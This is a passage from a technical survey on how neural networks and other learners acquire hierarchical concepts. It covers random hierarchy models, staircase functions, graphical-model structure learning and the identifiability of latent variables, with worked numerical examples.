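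To test whether the deep networks had grouped the synonyms, the researchers also swapped synonyms in the input and measured how much each layer's activity changed. With too few examples, the swaps changed the activity a lot. At about c × m^L examples, the layers from the second onwards became insensitive to swaps at the lowest level, and later layers became insensitive to swaps at higher levels too, so the layers had come to mirror the levels of the hierarchy. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) calls for tools for inspecting AI systems to track such levels explicitly.

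Cagnetta and colleagues then chose rules for which no group of symbols was more common under one label than another. Deep networks did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible strings, so depth alone isn't enough. Deep networks also failed when trained in a way that barely changes their internal features.

For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the formula gives about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. This estimate assumes three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms per feature. The researchers chose these values because they seemed reasonable, so the agreement is only weak evidence that photographs have this structure.

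### A proof that goes layer by layer

The estimate for deep networks was originally based on experiments and an approximate calculation. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) then proved that a deep convolutional network can learn such a hierarchy from strings and labels alone. The network needs a polynomial number of training steps and m^((1+o(1))L) examples, where o(1) shrinks towards zero as the strings get longer.

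The proof assumes an unusual kind of training, in which the researchers train one layer at a time:

1. The lowest layer learns to predict the label from just the first group of s symbols. It does this by linear regression on fixed random features, so gradient descent reliably finds the best solution.
2. The best prediction for a group is the probability of each label given that group. Synonyms have the same probabilities, so the layer gives them almost the same output.
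3. The researchers freeze this layer and apply it to every group in the string. This leaves a string that is shorter by a factor of s.
4. The next layer treats these outputs as its symbols and learns in the same way. The top layer has only one group left, which covers the whole original string, and it outputs the label.

Small errors in one layer could grow in the next. The random features prevent this by keeping the outputs for synonyms close together and moving those for different symbols far apart. The lowest layer needs the most examples because it is furthest from the label. With m = 4 and L = 5, the five layers need 1,024, 256, 64, 16 and 4 examples, or 1,364 in total, again without constants. The constants are large, and the bound also includes m², v², s and L, which multiply to 2,560 when v = 4, along with further factors.

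The network isn't given the rules, but its designers must know the branching factor s to cut the string in the right places. Ren and colleagues leave open whether the proof extends to hierarchies of unknown shape. They also assume that every possible group of symbols appears reasonably often, and that groups that aren't synonyms differ enough in their label probabilities. They show that randomly drawn rules usually meet these assumptions, at least when the numbers of levels, symbols and synonyms grow slowly with the length of the string.

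Ren and colleagues suggest that this approach works for other hierarchies that meet three conditions:

- **Correlation with the output.** The label must be correlated with the lower-level parts. Otherwise the lowest layer has nothing to learn from before the higher layers exist.
- **A clean signal.** A lower layer trained on the label must not pick up patterns that belong to higher levels. The Random Hierarchy Model meets this condition because the choice between synonyms has no effect on the label.
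- **Weak identifiability.** In fitting the label, the layer must learn features that later layers can use. These don't have to be the original symbols. The label probabilities, for example, work just as well.

These conditions are sufficient, but Ren and colleagues don't claim they are necessary. Their theorem also proves only half of the conjectured gap between deep and shallow networks, that deep networks can learn these hierarchies efficiently. The other half, that shallow networks need about m^(s^L) examples, still rests on experiments and heuristic arguments.

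### Staircases and leaps

A function can also have a helpful hierarchy when the inputs are completely random. Suppose that each of d inputs is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and that the output depends on only four of them, z₁ to z₄. The learner doesn't know which four. Compare two possible targets:

- f = z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄
- g = z₁z₂z₃z₄

The target g is the parity of four bits. Although f contains g and has three more terms, a network can learn f much faster. The output of f is correlated with z₁ by itself, so gradient descent soon finds z₁. The network then needs only one more variable to fit z₁z₂, and after that it can find z₃ and z₄ in the same way. Finding only some of the variables in a parity doesn't help, so to learn g the network has to find all four at once.

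Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, named this kind of structure and proved that networks can learn such functions in polynomial time with a form of layer-by-layer training. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extended the idea to functions with some missing steps. They write the function as a sum of products, put the products in an order, and count the variables in each product that appeared in no earlier one. The function's leap is the largest of these counts, using the order that makes the largest count as small as possible. So f has a leap of 1 and g has a leap of 4.

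They conjecture that ordinary networks need about d^(k−1) training steps to learn a function with a leap of k, or about d steps if k is 1. With 100 inputs, and ignoring constants, f would take about 100 steps and g about a million. Adding the single term z₁z₂ to g lowers its leap to 2, which would cut the number of steps to about 100. Each step uses a new example, so the number of examples needed is the same as the number of steps.

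In one experiment with 100 input variables, the target was a sum of four products, which contained the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 relevant variables. The error stayed level for long periods, then fell quickly each time the network found the next product. The biggest leap, from 9 to 14 variables, took the longest.

The proof is narrower than the conjecture. It applies to two-layer networks, inputs drawn from a normal distribution, a representative subclass of functions and a modified training procedure. For inputs made up of 1s and −1s, the conjecture must also exclude some rare combinations of coefficients, because it is known that two-layer networks cannot learn some functions with a leap of 1 in about d steps.

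### When the lower levels give no hint

Many hierarchies have no such staircase. Ren and colleagues justify their first condition by citing *Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions* (Li and Mossel, 2025), which studies trees of functions on independent inputs. Li and Mossel keep each input with a certain probability, otherwise redraw it at random, and compare the tree's outputs before and after. They prove that if every part of the tree is at least somewhat nonlinear, the correlation between the two outputs shrinks exponentially as levels are added.

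Suppose each input stays the same with 90% probability, and each part of the tree outputs the majority of three bits. After one level, the correlation between the old and new outputs is 0.86. After five levels it is 0.55, and after ten it is 0.17. If each part instead computes the parity of two bits, the correlation falls to 0.03 after five levels.

The output of such a function is almost uncorrelated with any feature that combines only a few inputs. To correlate substantially with the output, a feature must combine a number of inputs that grows exponentially with the depth of the tree. A network that starts with simple features therefore gets almost no indication that it is making progress.

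How hard this makes learning depends on the parts. If the parts are uncorrelated with each of their inputs, as in parity, Li and Mossel show that a noisy form of gradient descent on fully connected networks needs more than polynomial time. For majorities, their lower bound for this method is only polynomial, so learning may still be feasible. They also prove stronger bounds for statistical-query learners, but for a harder task in which the labels may not exactly fit any function in the class.

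This is consistent with the proof for the Random Hierarchy Model. The label generates that model's strings, so they aren't independent random inputs, and the rules leave enough correlation between the label and the lower levels to learn from. Li and Mossel note that the known successes of gradient descent on such generated data occur where the output is fairly stable under noise.

### Backward feature correction

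Even when lower-level features are correlated with the output, training one layer at a time can fail because the signal isn't clean. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, illustrate this with the target

x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)².

The efficient way to learn the target is to learn x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ first and then use that to build the last term. But a lower layer trained on its own is optimized to fit as much of the whole target as it can, so it may instead learn (x₁² + √0.1 x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴. This mixes in x₃, and any layer built on top will carry the same error.

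If all the layers train together, the higher ones gradually learn the complicated last term. The lower layer then no longer has to fit that term, so x₃ drops out of its feature. Allen-Zhu and Li call this backward feature correction. They also observed it in AlexNet, an image-recognition network. They trained only its first layer for 80 rounds, until its features stopped improving. When they then trained all the layers together, the first layer's features improved further.

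They proved that this lets deep networks learn certain hierarchies of quadratic functions in polynomial time, and they know of no other simple algorithm that can. Methods with fixed features provably need more than polynomial time or data. The theorem requires each level to contribute much less to the output than the one below it. Image data seem to behave a little like this, since a network with two hidden layers classifies over 75% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and going from seven layers to eight raises accuracy by less than one percentage point. However, the theorem covers only networks whose depth grows extremely slowly with the number of inputs, and Ren and colleagues describe its training algorithm as highly specialised.

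With backward feature correction, a network can start learning complex concepts before its simpler ones are final. It may begin with a rough version of a simple concept and refine it only after learning how more complex concepts use it.

### Learning a hierarchy from text

Language models learn mostly by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, without labels. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, studied this with strings from the Random Hierarchy Model. In place of labels, a network can use other symbols in the string to identify synonyms, because synonyms have the same correlations with those symbols. These correlations are strongest between symbols with the same parent and weaken as the nearest common ancestor gets more distant.

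In one experiment, the hierarchy had three levels with 32 symbols each, and each symbol could be rewritten as any of eight pairs of symbols. By the study's formula, leaving out constants, correlations within a pair become detectable after 256 examples, those between neighbouring pairs after about 16,000, and those across the whole string after about a million. The error of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, also fell in steps as the training set grew. In experiments with Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles, more data stopped helping at a point that depended on how much context the network was given.

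In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) turned this into a prediction about real text. With P tokens of training data, sampling noise is about 1/√P. If the correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−β), the model can use about P^(1/(2β)) tokens of context. If the uncertainty about the next token that more context could remove falls as n^(−γ) with context length n, the model's avoidable error falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

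They measured β and γ for two collections of text and compared the predictions with models they trained from scratch:

| Text | β | γ | Predicted exponent γ/(2β) | Fall in avoidable error with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short stories written by AI) | 0.88 | 0.325 | 0.185 | 35% |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.94 | 0.265 | 0.141 | 28% |

The predictions agreed well with the measured learning curves. They weren't fully independent of the models, because the researchers estimated γ from the errors of models trained on the most data, though different architectures gave similar values of γ. The tests covered contexts of only a few tens of tokens. The formula doesn't include a hidden hierarchy, so the results more directly support the idea that models learn to use increasingly long contexts than the idea that they recover a tree.

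Predicting tokens is also an inefficient way to learn the higher levels of a hierarchy, because every level adds distance between a hidden symbol and the tokens. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) analyses an alternative in which the learner predicts its own hidden symbols. The learner first groups synonyms by the symbols that tend to occur near them and replaces each group with a new symbol, then does the same with the new symbols. The distance to the prediction target is the same at every level, so higher levels are no harder to learn than the lowest.

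Ignoring constants and logarithms, token prediction needs v × m^(L+1) examples, while this method needs only v × m³, however many levels there are. For a ten-level hierarchy with v = 8 and m = 4, these formulas give about 34 million examples for token prediction and 512 for this method. Korchinski and colleagues proved the v × m³ result for a clustering algorithm, under assumptions similar to those of Ren and colleagues. In experiments, they found the same growth with m for a neural network they designed and for data2vec, an existing method that trains a network to predict its own internal representations.

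Neither method can discover the labels at the top, though. In the tiny hierarchy above, a learner without labels could at best learn that AB, CA, BC and CB are the possible combinations. Nothing in the strings shows that AB belongs with CA, so someone has to supply that grouping.

### Concepts that are useful on their own

In all these cases, a network can learn an intermediate concept when that concept helps it predict something before it has learned the rest of the hierarchy. "Wheel" is a good candidate, because wheels are evidence of a car even to a learner that knows nothing about engines or doors. An intermediate result in a parity calculation is a poor candidate, because it doesn't help predict the answer until the rest of the calculation is done, which fits the trouble people have with parity.

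Human concepts may have another advantage because people name many of them. In *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, Daniely (2026) argues that labels such as "wheel" and "window" give a network parts of the hierarchy that people use. He proves that networks can learn very deep hierarchies with enough such labels.

But real language is more ambiguous than the Random Hierarchy Model, where every group of symbols has exactly one parent. A word like "bank" has several meanings, and the surrounding words determine which one applies. Cagnetta and Wyart also point to earlier experiments in which the training data fitted both a hierarchical and a non-hierarchical explanation, and neither recurrent networks nor transformers consistently learned the hierarchical one.

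A concept's usefulness also depends on what the learner has to predict. In the tiny hierarchy, A and B stay separate because they lead to different labels. If each label were as likely after A as after B in every position, a learner trained on the labels would not need to distinguish A from B. Similarly, a network that only has to tell vehicles from animals might never separate cars from lorries, although people find the distinction useful for other purposes.

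## Graphical models: learning which variables depend on which

A learner that tries to model everything it observes, instead of predicting a single label, can't estimate the probability of every combination of variables separately, because even 30 yes/no variables have over a billion combinations. Graphical models make the task manageable by assuming that each variable depends directly on only a few others, which the learner can sometimes identify from data.

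### Two ways to draw a car that won't start

Four yes/no facts might describe a car on a winter morning: there was a frost (F), the battery is flat (B), the tank is empty (T), and the car won't start (C). They have 16 combinations, and the probabilities must sum to 1, so a full probability table needs 15 numbers.

A directed graphical model, or Bayesian network, has an arrow into each variable from each of its parents, the variables it directly depends on, and the arrows never form a loop. Here the graph is F → B → C ← T. Specifying the probabilities takes one number for frost, two for a flat battery (with and without frost), one for an empty tank, and four for the car not starting (one for each combination of battery and tank), for a total of eight instead of 15. The reduction grows quickly with the number of variables. With 30 yes/no variables and at most two parents each, 120 numbers are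 enough.

An undirected model, or Markov random field, has links without arrows. Two variables with no link between them are independent once we know all the others. If the car won't start and the tank is full, the battery is probably flat, so knowing C makes B and T dependent. B and T therefore need a link, although neither affects the other. With this link, the graph no longer shows that B and T are independent before anyone tries the car, and the model needs nine numbers.

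A concept such as "flat battery" is a variable in these models. If the learner observes it, the learner only has to find which other variables it is connected to. Otherwise, the learner has to introduce it as a latent variable, which is often much harder.

### Trees

The easiest graphs to learn are trees, which have no loops even if we ignore the direction of the arrows. In 1968, Chow and Liu, in *Approximating Discrete Probability Distributions with Dependence Trees*, showed how to find the tree that best approximates a given distribution. Their method uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces our uncertainty about another. They proved that the gap between the true distribution and the best model on a given tree is a constant minus the sum of the mutual information along the tree's links. The best tree is therefore the one with the largest sum, and a learner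 can build it link by link. Their example has four yes/no variables:

1. Calculate the mutual information of all six pairs. It is 0.189 for x₂ and x₃, 0.079 for x₁ and x₂, 0.0051 for x₄ with any of the others, and 0.00005 for x₁ and x₃.
2. Link the strongest pair, x₂ and x₃.
3. Link the next strongest, x₁ and x₂.
4. Continue down the list, skipping any pair that would close a loop. The three pairs with x₄ are tied, so x₄ can join the tree at any point, and the tree is complete.

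The three links add up to about 0.27, so they reduce the gap from about 0.36, for a model that treats all four variables as independent, to about 0.09. A gap remains partly because x₁ and x₃, much like the battery and the tank, are almost independent of each other although both depend on x₂. A tree that links both to x₂ makes them clearly dependent on each other.

The method compares pairs of variables instead of searching through the possible trees. Chow and Liu applied it to handwritten digits, each described by 96 yes/no measurements, which form 4,560 pairs but over 10^186 possible trees. With one tree for each numeral, their system misread 0.417% of the test digits, compared with 0.901% when it treated the measurements as independent. Linking each measurement to the previous one gave an error rate of 0.829%, so most of the improvement came from finding the right links.

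Learning a tree takes less data when the true distribution is itself tree-structured. Bhattacharyya, Price and Gayen (2020) proved in *Near-Optimal Learning of Tree-Structured Distributions by Chow-Liu* that the number of examples needed to come within ε of the best tree then grows roughly as p/ε, where p is the number of variables, but is otherwise at least on the order of p²/ε². With 100 variables and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is 1,000 examples compared with a million.

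### Variables with few neighbours

Loops make learning harder because correlations can mislead. Two linked variables may look independent if an indirect path between them cancels the effect of the link, and distant variables may be more strongly correlated than neighbours.

Researchers often study this problem with the Ising model, an undirected model that physicists invented to describe magnets. Each variable zᵢ is 1 or −1, and the probability of a combination is proportional to exp(Σ Aᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + Σ θᵢzᵢ). Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between variables i and j, and is zero if there is no link. θᵢ biases variable i towards one of its values.

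If each variable has at most d neighbours, a learner could test every possible set of neighbours for each variable, but with 1,000 variables and d = 5, there are about eight trillion sets per variable. *Efficiently learning Ising models on arbitrary graphs* (Bresler, 2014) gives a much faster method. To find the neighbours of a variable u, the algorithm builds a list by repeatedly adding the variable that has the most influence on u given those already chosen. Bresler proved that as long as some neighbours are missing, at least one of them has an influence above a fixed threshold. The algorithm may also add variables that aren't neighbours, but each addition reduces the uncertainty about u by at least a fixed amount, so the list stays short. The algorithm then removes the variables that have no influence on u once the rest of the list is known.

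This takes f(d) log p examples and f(d)p² log p steps, so for a fixed d, the running time grows with p about as fast as it does for trees. But f(d) is doubly exponential in d, so the guarantee is useful only when variables have very few neighbours.

Klivans and Meka (2017), in *Learning Graphical Models Using Multiplicative Weights*, reduced this cost by treating the problem as one of prediction. In an Ising model, the probability that a variable is 1 depends on a weighted sum of its neighbours' values. Their algorithm learns the weights for each variable as follows:

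1. It gives every other variable two votes, one for agreeing with the target variable and one for disagreeing. All votes start with the same weight.
2. For each example, it adds up the weighted votes and converts the total into a predicted probability.
3. It compares the prediction with the actual value and reduces the weight of votes for the wrong value relative to the others.
4. After enough examples, the votes that remain important come from the neighbours.

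This requires about e^(O(λ)) log(p)/η⁴ examples, where p is the number of variables, λ is the largest total strength of the terms that affect any one variable, and η is the strength of the weakest link. Going from a thousand variables to a million at most doubles the number of examples, though each example takes about a million times as long to process. The exponential dependence on λ is unavoidable in general, because when links are strong, the variables agree so often that examples showing which of them are directly linked become rare.

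More recent work weakens these conditions. *Estimating Ising Models in Total Variation Distance* (2025) describes methods that limit the strength of the interactions as a whole instead of at each variable, which lets them handle some models where every variable interacts with every other. For some classes of models, the number of examples needed now grows only polynomially with λ. Other researchers have dropped the assumption that examples are independent, since a learner often watches a single system change over time. According to *Better Models and Algorithms for Learning Ising Models from Dynamics* (2025), Jason Gaitonde and Elchanan Mossel have shown that learning from such a system can require about as little data and time as learning from independent examples.

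The Ising model has only pairwise interactions. If up to t variables can interact at once, Klivans and Meka's method still needs few examples, but its running time grows to p^(O(t)). They give evidence that this is close to the best possible, because a faster method would also have to solve noisy parity, which is a special case. If a label is the noisy parity of three random bits, the bits and the label have a four-way interaction, but any three of them look independent. *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) notes that researchers still widely expect the general noisy parity problem to be hard, even at noise rates as low as 1/√p. For 10,000 bits, that means 1% of the labels are wrong.

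### The best directed graph

Directed graphs can be hard to learn even with unlimited data. *Large-Sample Learning of Bayesian Networks is NP-Hard* (Chickering, Meek and Heckerman, 2012) proves that, even given the true distribution, it is NP-hard to find the directed graph that represents it exactly with the fewest parameters. This holds even if the learner can check in a single step whether any two variables are independent given any others. The problem remains NP-hard if each variable may have at most three parents.

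The proof starts from a known hard problem, which is to remove as few arrows as possible from a graph so that no loops remain. It replaces each arrow with a small group of observed variables that depend on a hidden one. The learner can describe each group without the hidden variable in two ways, one of which needs two more parameters. Using the smaller description for every group would create a loop. To find the valid graph with the fewest parameters, the learner must use the larger description as rarely as possible, which solves the original problem.

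Restricting the learner to simpler graphs doesn't always make the search easier. The best tree is easy to find, but Chickering and colleagues note that the best path, a tree in which no variable has more than two links, is hard to find. Allowing graphs more complex than trees also makes the search hard. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree, and trees have treewidth 1. *Advances in Learning Bayesian Networks of Bounded Treewidth* (2014) reports that finding the best directed graph is NP-hard for any treewidth limit above 1.

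Extra knowledge can make the problem feasible. If each variable has only a few parents and the independences in the data exactly match those of some graph on the observed variables, the number of independence tests needed is polynomial. Hidden variables can break this match, as they do in the hardness proof. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Exact Bayesian Structure Learning* (Ordyniak and Szeider, 2012) shows that finding the best network takes only linear time if the learner already knows which links are possible and these links form a graph with low treewidth and few links per variable.

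### Which hidden variables a learner can find

Latent variables can make even small models hard to learn. A restricted Boltzmann machine is an Ising model with observed and hidden variables, in which every link joins an observed variable to a hidden one. In *Learning Restricted Boltzmann Machines via Influence Maximization*, Bresler, Koehler and Moitra (2018) proved that a few hidden variables can produce any interaction among the observed variables they are linked to, including a noisy parity. Learning such a machine is therefore at least as hard as learning the parity of a few bits from noisy examples, even if the number of hidden variables is constant and the learner may describe the observed data in any efficiently computable form.

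The same paper shows that learning becomes easy if all interactions are ferromagnetic, meaning that linked variables only push each other towards the same value, and the values θᵢ are zero or positive. Effects along different paths then can't cancel out. Setting more variables to 1 makes the others more likely to be 1, though each further variable adds less. A greedy algorithm can therefore find which observed variables share a hidden neighbour. If each variable has few links and their strengths are within fixed limits, this takes nearly quadratic time and a number of examples that grows with log p. *Learning Restricted Boltzmann Machines with Arbitrary External Fields* (2019) explains why such a machine can't represent a parity. Any two observed variables that share a hidden neighbour have a pairwise interaction, which positive links can't cancel, whereas a parity has no pairwise interactions.

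Latent trees, in which the learner observes only the leaves, are another case where learning can be feasible. Biologists use them to reconstruct how living species descended from extinct ancestors. If every variable has two values, both equally likely, the correlation between two leaves is the product of the correlations along the path between them, and this makes it possible to find the hidden part of the tree. Suppose leaves a and b share one hidden parent, c and d share another, each leaf has a correlation of 0.8 with its parent, and the two parents have a correlation of 0.5:

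1. The correlation between a and b is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and so is that between c and d. For any other pair, it is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32.
2. There are three ways to divide the leaves into two pairs. The correct one gives a product of 0.64 × 0.64, about 0.41, while the other two give 0.32 × 0.32, about 0.10. The learner can therefore tell which leaves belong together.
3. Dividing the smaller product by the larger gives 0.25. Its square root, 0.5, is the strength of the link between two variables that nobody has observed.

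The algorithms in *Learning Latent Tree Graphical Models* (2010) also reconstruct trees from distances between pairs of observed variables. In *Learning and Testing Latent-Tree Ising Models Efficiently*, Choo, Dagan and colleagues (2022) proved that a learner can match the distribution of the leaves in polynomial time, however weak or strong the links are. Ignoring logarithms and constants, their method needs p⁴/ε² examples for p leaves and error ε if the learner knows the shape of the tree, and p¹⁴/ε⁶ if it doesn't. The only earlier method without restrictions on the links needed at least p⁸⁹/ε¹⁸. The new numbers are still impractical, but they are upper bounds, and the best known lower bound is only about p/ε².

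These trees can be learned efficiently because each variable has only two values. If two different probabilities for a parent can lead to the same probabilities for its child, then the child is independent of the parent and the link can be dropped. Variables with more values can pass on some distinctions and lose others. For example, a chain of four-state hidden variables can record the current bit of a string and whether the number of relevant 1s so far is even. Each step discards the old bit but keeps the parity.

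*Learning nonsingular phylogenies and hidden Markov models* (Mossel and Roch, 2006) uses this chain to show that learning hidden Markov models (sequences of hidden states that each produce an observation) is at least as hard as learning noisy parity. It also proves that learning becomes feasible if the determinant of each link's table of probabilities is not too close to zero, which ensures that no link completely loses a distinction between states. A similar condition makes latent trees learnable when their variables take more than two values.

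In these cases the learner matches what it can observe, but it doesn't always recover the hidden variables. Bresler and colleagues point out that observed data can't uniquely determine the links and strengths in a restricted Boltzmann machine. Their algorithm therefore outputs a model of only the observed variables.

### Using a graph to act

A learner may know a graph and all its strengths but still be unable to generate new examples from it efficiently. *A computational phase transition for learning-to-sample from Ising models* (Risteski and Vuong, 2026) constructs Ising models whose strengths are easy to learn but from which no efficient algorithm can produce new typical examples, assuming that the computational Diffie–Hellman problem, a standard problem in cryptography, is hard. Each example encodes a message with a valid digital signature, so producing a new one amounts to forging a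 signature. Even with the exact strengths and many examples, an efficient learner can only repeat the encoded content of its training data or produce outputs that almost never occur under the true distribution. The interactions in these models can be only slightly stronger than those for which efficient methods are known.

Agents face a similar problem when they plan. A factored Markov decision process describes an environment with a directed graph linking the variables at one moment to the variables they affect at the next. The earlier room of 20 objects with 10 possible conditions each has 10^20 states. If the objects stand in a row, the agent has five possible actions, and each object's next condition depends on the action, its own condition and that of the object to its left, then each object needs a table of at most 500 rows with nine probabilities each. The whole room needs at most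 90,000 probabilities, compared with about 5 × 10^40 for a table of complete states.

In 1999, Michael Kearns and Daphne Koller showed that an agent that knows the graph can learn to act nearly optimally in a number of steps polynomial in the size of these small tables, provided it has a way to plan. The agent can often also learn the graph. Since all arrows run forward in time, they can't form a loop, so the agent can choose each object's parents separately. If each object has at most two parents among 20 objects, there are only 211 options per object. This avoids the difficulty in Chickering and colleagues' proof, where the choices affect each other.

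Planning can remain hard because dependence spreads over time. In this room, the condition of the last object depends on two objects after one step and on all 20 after 19 steps. The best action may therefore depend on the complete state, even though each small table involves only a few variables. Michael Littman proved in 1997, without relying on any unproved assumption, that planning in environments with such compact descriptions takes exponential time in the worst case. A graph with few links can greatly reduce the data an agent needs, but it doesn't provide the efficient planning that Kosoy also requires of a frugal universal prior.

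### Trees, rings and chains in human thought

People seem to organise different subjects with different kinds of graph, such as a tree for animals, a ring for colours and a line for political views. In *The discovery of structural form* (2008), Charles Kemp and Joshua Tenenbaum asked how a learner could find out which kind of graph suits a subject.

Their graphs connect objects such as animals, and objects close together in the graph tend to have similar features. This is the same learning problem with the rows and columns of the data table swapped, so that each animal is a variable and each feature is an example. The program considers eight forms, including separate clusters, chains, rings, trees and grids. Each form has a simple rule for growing a graph by splitting one node into two. Splitting a node in a chain, for instance, gives two neighbours in a longer chain. The program searches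 for the form and graph that best explain the data, with a prior that favours graphs with fewer nodes.

Given 33 animals and 110 features, the model selected a tree. With only five features per animal, it selected separate clusters, so the selected form can change as data accumulate. The tree's branching points are latent variables, and some correspond to categories that people name, such as birds. The model also arranged US Supreme Court judges in a chain from liberal to conservative based on their votes, and colours in a ring based on people's similarity judgments.

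The judges' votes are the best evidence that a form can come from the world, since nobody collected them to measure how people classify things. The animal and colour data came from people, so they may already contain the human bias. Kemp and Tenenbaum also supplied the eight forms, but in 2018 Brenden Lake, Neil Lawrence and Tenenbaum showed that a program can find similar structures without such a list, using only a preference for graphs with few links. That general preference may be enough to produce several of the forms people use.

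## When data determine the hidden variables

A learner can predict its observations perfectly and still describe them with the wrong hidden variables. Suppose a camera's images depend on two hidden variables, the position of an object and the brightness of the light. A learner might instead use two mixtures of position and brightness. *DSReg* (2026) points out that this learner predicts the scene just as well, but a controller that can change only one of the learner's variables can't move the object without also changing the light.

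Latent variables are identifiable if the distribution of the data determines them up to a stated set of transformations. Some transformations are harmless, such as reordering the variables or measuring position from the right instead of the left, and no data could settle these choices. Mixing position with brightness does matter, so a learner needs something that rules out such mixtures.

### Two models of the same images

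Suppose a function f turns position z₁ and brightness z₂ into an image, where z₁ and z₂ are independent and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new variables, w₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

1. Both new variables have mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1.
2. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. They are jointly normal, so they are also independent, and the pair has exactly the same distribution as z₁ and z₂.
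3. A second model can draw w₁ and w₂ at random, rotate them back and apply f. It produces every image with the same probability as the first model.
4. The two models still disagree about each image. If position and brightness are both 1, then w₁ is 0 and w₂ is about 1.41, and moving the object changes both.

In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) use a rotation like this to illustrate that any model of this type is unidentifiable if its latent variables have a single fixed distribution.

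Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers independent latent variables from mixtures of them. It can work if the mixing is linear and the latent variables are not normally distributed. For example, two independent uniform variables fill a square centered at 0, and rotating it by 45 degrees gives a diamond with new coordinates w₁ and w₂. When w₁ is at its largest, w₂ can only be 0, so the rotated variables are dependent and the learner can reject them.

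Nonlinear mixing removes this clue. We can reshape each uniform variable into a normal one, rotate the pair, and reshape the results back into uniform variables. The new variables are also independent, but each depends on both of the originals. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that nonlinear ICA is unidentifiable in general. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that if two or more independent latent variables have a density, they can be completely mixed in infinitely many ways without changing their distribution.

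Locatello and colleagues also tested whether existing methods find the right variables anyway. They trained over 12,000 variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few latent variables and then reconstruct it, using six methods with six settings each, seven sets of images and 50 random seeds. They knew the true factors behind the images, such as an object's shape, so they could score how well each learned variable tracked a single factor. The seed and the settings affected the scores more than the method did. Without the true factors, there seemed to be no way to tell which models were good. Real data may still have structure that lets a method find the right variables, but only if the method's bias matches the data.

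### Ruling out the mixtures

One remedy is to observe something that changes the distribution of the latent variables. Suppose the camera records in several sessions, and the learner knows which session each image comes from. In one session, position still has variance 1 but brightness has variance 4. Then w₁ and w₂ have covariance (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, so they are no longer independent, and the learner can detect the rotation.

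Khemakhem and colleagues proved a general theorem of this kind. It makes three main assumptions:

- The learner observes an auxiliary variable u, such as a session, a time or a class label. Given u, the latent variables are independent, and each has a distribution from an exponential family (a broad group that includes the normal distributions) with k parameters that depend on u.
- Different values of the latent variables never produce the same observation, apart from independent noise.
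- With n latent variables, u has at least nk + 1 values at which the parameters differ in sufficiently varied ways.

The data then determine the latent variables up to a transformation of each one and a linear map. Under further conditions, which usually hold, the linear map only reorders the variables. For five normal variables whose means and variances both change, k = 2, so 11 sessions are enough. But if only the means change, w₁ and w₂ stay independent in every session, so the rotation remains undetectable.

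In a simulation with five latent variables and 40 segments of data, the method's estimates had an average correlation of over 0.95 with the true values, while three kinds of autoencoder that ignored the segments did poorly. Khemakhem and colleagues also claimed in the published paper that the theorem covered discrete observations, which would include text, but they later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim.

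Class labels can also help in another way if the classes involve different concepts. Suppose bats have wings and fur, magpies have wings and black-and-white colouring, and pandas have fur and black-and-white colouring. A learner can isolate wings by comparing bats with pandas, because pandas have the other two features but no wings. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) calls the general condition structural diversity. For every concept, some group of classes must contain exactly one class with that concept, while the other classes in the group together include every other concept.

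Their theorem also assumes that the concepts are independent given the class, that a smooth, invertible function produces the observations, and that the examples are varied enough. The learner also needs an inductive bias toward models with few links between classes and concepts. The data then determine each class-dependent concept up to its position in the list and an invertible rescaling. The data also separate background factors such as lighting from these concepts, but not from one another.

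The condition fails for dog breeds if only overlapping features like "barks" and "furry" define them. Even then, comparing two classes can separate the concepts unique to one from those of the other. On pictures of clothes, Zheng and colleagues' method found variables that seem to control a pullover's sleeve length, torso length and shoulder width. But the concepts it can find depend on which classes someone has labelled.

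A learner may need only a few concepts, not every latent variable. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept as a linear function of the latent variables. It uses data sets selected so that certain concepts lie near particular values, such as a set of portraits that includes only people with broad smiles. If the concepts are linearly independent and the selections differ enough, about n + 2 data sets identify n concepts up to order, scale and shift. About 12 data sets would be enough for ten concepts, even if the portraits depend on thousands of latent variables.

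Other latent variables are dependent because one causes another, as when cold weather drains a car's battery. Observation alone can't identify these variables, because a model could replace the battery's charge with the combined effect of everything but the weather on the battery, and still produce the same data. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses interventions. A perfect intervention removes the influence of a variable's usual causes, as when a mechanic charges the battery to a random level regardless of the weather.

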